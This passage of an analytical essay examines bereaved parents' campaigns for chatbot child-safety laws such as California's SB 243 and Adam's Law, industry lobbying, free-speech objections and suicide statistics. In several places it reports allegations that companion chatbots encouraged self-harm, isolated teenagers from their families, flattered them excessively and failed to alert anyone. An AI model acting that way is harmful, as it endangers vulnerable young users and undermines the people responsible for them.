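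Garcia had more success in California. According to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from State Senator Steve Padilla's office, she held a press conference with Padilla in 2025 to support his chatbot bill, SB 243, and testified for it at several hearings. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that October. Companies that run companion chatbots must now remind minors that they are talking to an AI, keep sexual content from them, and have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Families can sue companies that break these rules.

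Garcia said after the signing that a companion chatbot would no longer be able to speak to a child about suicide. The law requires a protocol that refers users to crisis services, but it does not ban the subject. A second bill on companion chatbots, AB 1064, did not become law that year. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office (2025) described its supporters' "deep disappointment".

The Raines campaigned for another California law the following year. CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* covered their call for "guardrails" in August 2026. About two weeks later, on 10 September, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. The Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) carried a photograph from that day of Maria Raine sitting among legislators and holding a picture of her son.

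Parts of Adam's Law closely match the family's complaints. Matthew Raine told senators that OpenAI did not call parents when it flagged a child's messages. The new law requires companies to notify a parent of a credible threat of imminent self-harm, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Padilla's office. Companies are also liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harmful output, including messages that encourage self-harm or isolate a child from family.

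The legislators who wrote Adam's Law said they had worked "side by side with families", but the parents' influence is hard to separate from that of legislators and child-safety groups. The bill passed by 39 votes to 0 and 64 to 4. SB 243, an earlier bill that carried no child's name, had passed almost as easily, by 33 to 3 and 59 to 1, so the vote totals don't show that Adam's name won the later bill much support.

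The parents have taken sides between rival bills in Congress. In April 2026 the Raines, Garcia and another mother, Mandi Furniss, sent the leaders of two Senate committees a letter that hundreds of others also signed. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* reports that they backed Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban chatbots from interacting with under-18s. A competing bill from Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, the CHATBOT Act, which OpenAI had backed, would require companies to build "family accounts" through which parents control their children's use. The parents did not name that bill, but they criticised proposals that offered only "the bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support".

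They have also joined parents who blame social media for their children's deaths. The Star's *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety*, reprinted from The New York Times, describes a video call in which Garcia told a group of these parents about Sewell. "We knew then that AI was our issue, too," recalled Julianna Arnold, who leads the advocacy group Parents Rise and whose daughter died in 2022.

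The older campaigners brought experience but also a record of defeats. Arnold attended the 2024 Senate hearing where Mark Zuckerberg apologised to parents. She thought that things might change, but they did not. In December 2025 the combined group protested in Washington against an attempt to block state AI laws, and some lawmakers refused to meet them.

### The companies' part in the new laws

Parents can get a law passed without controlling its contents. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found that technology companies had contributed heavily to many state chatbot bills. Some of those that became law in 2026 will exempt the majority of the most popular chatbots. NPR also reports that bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington largely follow SB 243, the bill Garcia campaigned for, which consumer advocates consider friendly to the industry.

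The exemptions can depend on a few words. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes an Arizona bill whose child-protection rules apply only to "an account holder who is a minor", so a company could escape them when a child uses a free chatbot without registering. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, who had welcomed SB 243 as an important first step, calls such wording a "technical loophole". In Slow Tech Revolution's *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*, a campaigner complains that lawmakers express shock at survivor parents' stories, "then do nothing, or pass bills that protect Big Tech companies". NPR's findings support part of this complaint.

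Companies also helped shape Adam's Law. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI's Ann O'Leary worked with the law's three authors. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Anthropic negotiated an exemption on the grounds that it does not allow users under 18. OpenAI denies causing Adam's death but supported the finished bill named after him.

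Even so, the law that came out of these talks requires independent audits, with results going to the state attorney general, and lets families sue over several kinds of violation. It also limits how long minors can use chatbots, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The Raines called it "a serious and much needed step forward". They had warned Congress in April about safeguards that technology companies would support, but a company's support does not by itself make a law weak.

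### What happened after earlier campaigns

A campaign can also win a law without preventing deaths. The best-known American success is Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which Candace Lightner founded in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her daughter. In a review of its first 25 years in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2006), James Fell and Robert Voas give MADD part of the credit for the fall in alcohol-related road deaths from about 30,000 in 1980 to under 17,000 in 2004. MADD's exact share is uncertain because laws, policing and public attitudes were changing at the same time.

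After a convicted sex offender killed seven-year-old Megan Kanka in New Jersey in 1994, her parents campaigned for the authorities to tell residents when such offenders moved nearby. Kristen Zgoba and colleagues (2008) compared offenders released before and after New Jersey adopted the resulting legislation, known as Megan's Law, and found no effect on sexual reoffending.

MADD campaigned against a danger that researchers had already measured, since alcohol impairs driving and a test can detect it in a driver. Megan's Law generalised from an unusual crime, because most people who sexually abuse children are relatives or acquaintances of the child. Whether the chatbot laws will resemble MADD's campaign or Megan's Law depends heavily on whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide, which a parent's testimony cannot establish.

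### Grief, proof and free speech

Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* expresses sympathy for grieving parents but argues that the accounts they construct serve a purpose for them "without necessarily being the truth". It groups Garcia's suit with earlier failed cases against the musicians Ozzy Osbourne and Judas Priest, the makers of the game *EverQuest*, and Netflix. The plaintiffs in those cases generally lost because the First Amendment protected the works and because they could not show that a song, game or programme had caused a suicide.

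The essayist also reads Sewell's chats differently from how his mother does. In one exchange that many reporters quoted as encouraging suicide, the chatbot went on to plead with him not to consider it. The essayist interprets Sewell's last conversation with the chatbot as fantasy role play, in which the system may not have recognised what he meant. This reading of ambiguous messages is plausible, but it does not clear Character.AI. The essayist concedes that the app's failure to alert anyone might amount to negligence.

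The families' best reply is that they offer evidence as well as grief. A chat log preserves both sides of a conversation, and a court can examine all of it, whereas nobody could recover how a listener had understood an Osbourne song. The essay does not discuss Adam Raine's chats, some of which are harder to explain as role play. Matthew Raine told senators that if ChatGPT had answered one message differently, "I believe Adam would be here today". He may be right, but a transcript cannot show what would have happened with a different answer or without the chatbot.

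Research has not filled the gap. The essayist says that supporters of SB 243 relied on two studies that had not been peer reviewed. The essayist also treats it as settled that social media does not harm young people's mental health. Jodi Halpern, a Berkeley bioethicist quoted in Padilla's announcement, cites "solid evidence" that social media addiction raises minors' risk of suicide. Researchers still disagree about social media, and chatbots are newer, so the essayist and Halpern are both too confident.

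The free-speech objection is to the remedies parents seek. The essay quotes the Foundation for Individual Rights in Expression (FIRE), which criticised Judge Anne Conway's ruling in Garcia's case for "only a cursory analysis of the First Amendment issues" and wanted higher courts to decide those issues at once. FIRE worries that a ban on fictional conversations about emotional crises would restrict the speech of developers and of users who are only role-playing. The essayist mostly agrees, but is less sure that text produced without intent or belief deserves the same protection as human speech.

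First Amendment challenges are a practical problem for the parents as well as a constitutional one. They have defeated many state laws on children's online safety, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). Adam's Law could face a challenge too, because it makes companies liable for the content of a chatbot's replies, including excessive flattery.

### Scale, and the figure of 1,500 a week

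A few deaths cannot show how common the danger is, and the Freethink essayist writes that "Moral panics also love tragic anecdotes." Garcia told the Senate that such harm was happening "to children in every State". She had spoken to parents around the country, but people who contact a campaigner are not a representative sample. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits over chatbot harms, but those harms are alleged. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told the hearing that three in four teenagers had used AI companions, but that figure doesn't show how many were harmed.

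The largest number in the debate is the estimate Matthew Raine cited from Sam Altman, of 1,500 people a week who might talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. Altman had worked this out aloud in an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in September 2025. He started from about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and supposed that about 10% of the world's people used ChatGPT:

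15,000 × 0.10 = 1,500

The starting number is about right. The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 14,000 a week, which would make the answer 1,400. The calculation then assumes that ChatGPT users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, so it estimates how many of the people who die by suicide each week also use ChatGPT. The answer would be the same for any product used by a tenth of the world, whether it caused deaths, prevented them or made no difference.

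Altman added that these people had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and that "we probably didn't save their lives". Raine's wording treats that guess as part of the estimate. Even if Altman guessed correctly, he was describing missed chances to help, not deaths that ChatGPT caused. Raine also said that OpenAI and Altman "know who these people are", but they could not have identified anyone from this estimate.

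A small number of cases can still justify action. Garcia compared chatbots to unsafe toys, and regulators recall a toy after a handful of injuries if they can see how it causes harm. The comparison works best for specific failures, such as a chatbot discouraging a child from confiding in his family, because a company can fix such a failure without knowing how many deaths the failure has contributed to.

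### Consent and imitation

Sewell and Adam could not consent to becoming the faces of a campaign, an objection Garcia raised herself before she went public. Under American law, a person's right to sue for invasion of privacy generally ends at death, so the decision falls to the parents. The parents have a strong claim to make it, but the boys had told the chatbots things they had not told their parents. Naming a law after a child also makes the choice hard to reverse, because legislators can amend Adam's Law in ways the Raines dislike and leave his name on it.

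The risk of imitation, which none of the critics above raises, bears on how the families and the press tell these stories. WHO advises journalists not to describe the method of a suicide, quote from a note or attribute the death to a single cause, and to say where readers can find help. The evidence behind this advice is strongest for famous people. In a 2020 *BMJ* paper that pooled earlier studies, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides were about 13% higher after reports of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports described the method, deaths by that method were about 30% higher. They found no clear increase after general reporting on suicide.

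Sewell and Adam were not celebrities, but their stories reached a very large audience, including teenagers who might identify with them. NPR and The Star both printed crisis-line numbers. The Senate testimony departed further from the guidance on reporting suicide, though that guidance was not written for bereaved witnesses. Raine described the method and quoted ChatGPT's last messages to Adam, and he and Sewell's mother both presented a chatbot as the cause of death.

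The families had reasons to give details. Raine told Booker and other readers in the Senate that OpenAI "should not be able to keep tragedies like Adam's a secret", and his central allegation concerns what ChatGPT told his son. Vague accounts had also failed to convince people. Jane Doe said that when she took her son to a psychologist, the response was "this is a chatbot, like this isn't real". Garcia tells every paediatrician and therapist she meets about companion chatbots so they can ask patients about them.

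These reasons justify quoting the chats, but they don't require making every detail public. A court needs to know exactly what instructions a chatbot gave, but senators and television audiences need to know only that it gave them.

### Who else benefits

The parents' lawyers, political allies and campaign partners have interests of their own. Edelson PC works on contingency, which commonly gives American injury lawyers a third or more of what a client recovers, so the firm has a financial stake in the size of any payment and in publicity that brings new clients. The new rights to sue under California's laws may create more work for such firms. Durbin, a former trial lawyer, told the hearing that giving victims a day in court "gets their attention in a hurry".

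Politicians gain attention too. Senator Hawley displayed posters of messages between a chatbot and Jane Doe's surviving son. He read out passages about self-harm and the family's religion but declined to read the sexual ones. Doe answered his questions about the messages, and Hawley did not name the boy. But her son still has a life to return to, so he has a stronger interest in privacy than either of the boys who died. The next day, Hawley's office, in *Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children* (2025), quoted Doe's account of her son's symptoms and promoted the senator's legislation.

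Campaign groups may want more than the families do. Meetali Jain hoped that Garcia's case would narrow technology companies' legal protections generally. In December 2025 the parents protested against a block on all state AI laws, only some of which concern children. A cause can also move far from its founder. Lightner left MADD in 1985 and later complained that it had become "neo-prohibitionist", when she had set out to stop drunk driving rather than drinking.

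Little evidence so far suggests that anyone has pushed these parents into advocacy or written their demands for them. Garcia approached her lawyers. Cynthia Montoya, a Colorado mother whose 13-year-old daughter Juliana died in 2023 after using Character.AI, contacted state lawmakers herself, NPR reports. At the hearing, each parent asked for something different. Doe wanted independent certification before release, Garcia wanted age checks to keep under-18s off chatbots, and Raine wanted GPT-4o either guaranteed safe or withdrawn.

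Raine also asked whether the country needs "youth companionship AI" at all. The law named after his son still lets companies offer companion chatbots to minors, but under stricter rules.
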